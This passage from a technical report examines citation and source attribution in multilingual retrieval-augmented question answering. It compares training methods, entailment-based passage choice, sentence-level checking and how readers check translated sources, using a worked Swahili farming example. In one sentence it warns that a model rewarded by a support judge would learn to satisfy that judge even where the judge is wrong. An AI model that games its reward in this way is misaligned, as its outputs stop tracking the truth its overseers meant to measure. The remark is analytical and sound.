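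The training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, starting its reasoning and search in a different language each time. The reward for each attempt is the share of the reference answer's three-letter sequences that the attempt contains, and the training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely.

The table compares CroSearch-R1 with Search-R1, an earlier method that also trains models to search with reinforcement learning. The scores are the percentage of the models' answers to MKQA questions that contain the reference answer.

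| Model and method | English | French | Thai | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 63.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CroSearch-R1 | 67.7 | 54.0 | 24.4 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 25.3 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CroSearch-R1 | 72.1 | 59.7 | 27.8 | 24.1 |

Accuracy rose in every language, but the gap did not consistently shrink. Arabic moved about 3 points closer to English with the 7-billion-parameter model but fell almost 4 points further behind with the smaller one. None of the four languages is low-resource in the sense that Yoruba is.

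The paper also reports larger gains on the three-letter measure, but these are less convincing because the training rewarded that measure. The reward also doesn't depend on sources, so a correct answer from memory scores as high as one based on a passage. To improve citations, the training would also have to reward answers that the cited passages support, and the model would then learn to satisfy whatever judge measured that support, even where the judge was wrong.

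Besides the cost of training, each question may need several searches and translations.

### Choosing the passage to cite

Muller and colleagues tested CORA, a system whose prompt often contained a passage that supported the answer but was not the retriever's first choice. To find that passage, they translated the question, answer and passages into English, then used an entailment model to score how likely each passage was to support the answer. They took the highest-scoring passage as the source.

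The table gives the percentage of answers that the chosen passage supported, according to human raters. The last column is the upper limit, the percentage of answers that at least one passage in the prompt supported.

| Language | Retriever's first choice | Entailment model's choice | Relative gain | Any passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 27.9 | 39.2 | 40.4% | 45.6 |
| Finnish | 38.7 | 46.0 | 19.0% | 50.9 |
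| Japanese | 11.8 | 29.1 | 146.2% | 37.3 |
| Russian | 27.5 | 39.6 | 43.9% | 40.9 |
| Telugu | 23.3 | 30.3 | 30.0% | 31.7 |
| **Average** | **25.8** | **36.8** | **55.9%** | **41.3** |

Muller and colleagues report an average gain of 55.9%, which is the mean of the five relative gains. Japanese raises this figure because its starting point was so low. Without Japanese, the mean would be 33%. The average across the five languages rose from 25.8 to 36.8, a relative gain of about 43%. This describes the overall improvement better than 55.9% does, although the 11-point rise is clearer than either percentage.

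The method achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. It needs translation and one entailment judgment per passage, or about five to ten judgments per question here.

It cannot fix the answer itself. Almost 60% of CORA's answers had no supporting passage in the prompt, so any citation for them would have been wrong. CORA's short answers are also easier to match to a source than full sentences would be.

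### Checking each sentence before output

If no passage supports a sentence, the system can delete it, search again or warn the reader. If it deletes every sentence that a judge rejects, the result depends on the judge's hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*. Where the supported share was *t* before, it becomes

*t*′ = *ht* / [*ht* + *f*(1 − *t*)]

GPT-4o mini accepted 87.2% of the supported French sentences in *MEMERAG* and 39.7% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, deleting the sentences it rejects would raise the supported share from 62% to 78%, but would also remove 13% of the supported sentences. The effect of deletion is calculated from a test of judges, not measured in a working system.

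A more accurate judge would delete fewer supported answers. Muller and colleagues tuned PaLM 2 on human ratings, and it recognised 86% to 96% of the supported answers that did not match the reference answer, including 92% in Telugu. A developer would have to measure the judge's error rates in Swahili before using it for that language.

Deleting sentences can make an answer misleading. If the judge removes a condition such as "only before flowering" but keeps the advice that depended on it, the answer may be wrong even though the sources support every remaining sentence. For medical or farming advice, searching again or showing a warning may be safer than deleting sentences.

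### A Swahili question through a combined pipeline

Suppose a farmer asks *Nini husababisha ugonjwa wa mlipuko wa mpunga?*, using a literal translation of "rice blast". The table shows how a system that combines several of these methods processes the question.

| Step | What should happen | New error it can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combine the question with its translation | The query includes "What causes rice blast?" and the Swahili original. | *Mlipuko* also means "outbreak", so the translator writes "What causes outbreaks of rice disease?" |
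| Search Swahili and English pages | The retriever finds an English manual and a Swahili farming page. | The wider search adds pages about other crop diseases. |
| Rerank | The five best passages include both pages. | The reranker drops the Swahili page because its training included little Swahili. |
| Translate the passages into English | The Swahili page's advice about nitrogen fertiliser keeps its meaning. | "Makes the disease worse" becomes "causes the disease". |
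| Write the answer in Swahili | The model names a fungus as the cause and adds that too much nitrogen makes the disease worse. | The model adds a fertiliser limit that neither page contains. |
| Choose a citation for each sentence | The manual supports the cause, and the Swahili page supports the advice. | The entailment model picks a passage about fertiliser that never mentions blast. |
| Check each sentence | The judge accepts both sentences. | The judge rejects the good advice about nitrogen, and the system deletes it. |

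None of these papers tested the whole chain. If each of the seven steps had an independent 5% chance of adding an error, about 70% of answers would have no errors. With a 1% chance per step, about 93% would have none. Later steps can correct some earlier mistakes, so the real figure could be higher.

The final check should use the original passages, since the faulty translation would support the claim that nitrogen causes blast. The system therefore has to keep a link from each translated passage to its original.

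Adding one method at a time is also wise. Several of the methods recover the same missed documents, so their combined gain will be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

### Whether the reader can check the source

Even if the system cites an English manual correctly, a farmer who reads only Swahili cannot check the answer. Citing only Swahili pages would make answers easier to check, but many subjects have few Swahili pages to cite.

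Human writers face the same shortage. According to *MegaWika* (2023), a dataset built from Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite, only 33% of the web citations in 49 non-English editions led to pages in the edition's own language, while 48% led to English pages. In the Xhosa, Pashto and Khmer editions, nearly 90% of the citations led to English pages, and the Xhosa edition cited no Xhosa pages.

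Sometimes the publisher has already translated the page. When Nguyen and colleagues asked AI products in Spanish about mental health, the most common sources were Spanish pages on US government sites such as MedlinePlus. A system should prefer the publisher's translation to the English version if the translation contains the same fact. For most pages, the system has to show the original, a machine translation, or both.

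Showing the cited passage only in its original English avoids translation errors and suits readers who know English well. Other readers can learn little from it beyond which website it came from.

A translation lets people who can't read the source's language compare the answer with the source. XOR-AttriQA provides some evidence that this can work. Its raters judged machine translations of English passages, and in four of the five languages, their verdicts differed from those of English-speaking raters no more often on translated passages than overall. In Russian, they differed on 11.7% of the translated passages, compared with 7.5% overall. Ordinary readers may do worse, because the raters had a set task and short Wikipedia passages.

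Readers may also fail to notice when a translation is wrong. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 museum visitors short Spanish messages alongside English translations. The visitors rated each translation and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages", for example, was mistranslated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". For this message, one picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the other showed notes on a wall.

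Visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning, and those with none did not reliably notice either. When an error was misleading, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often. Many relied on the translation because they could not assess it, not because they believed it was right.

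Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and each saw only one type of error, so the study could have missed a weak ability to spot mistakes. The messages were also short, and the stakes were low. But because every visitor saw both versions, the result is still direct evidence that adding the original does not protect people who cannot read it.

Showing both the original and its machine translation is still the best default. A reader with some English can compare names, numbers and dates, and anyone can pass the original to someone who can read it. The system should label the machine translation and highlight the sentence that supports the claim, so that the reader does not have to search a long page.

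If the model wrote its answer from a translation, the system should not show the reader only that translation as evidence. A translation mistake would appear in both the answer and the evidence, so the reader would see no conflict between them. The mistake is more likely to show up as a contradiction if the model read the original or the reader sees a translation from a different system.
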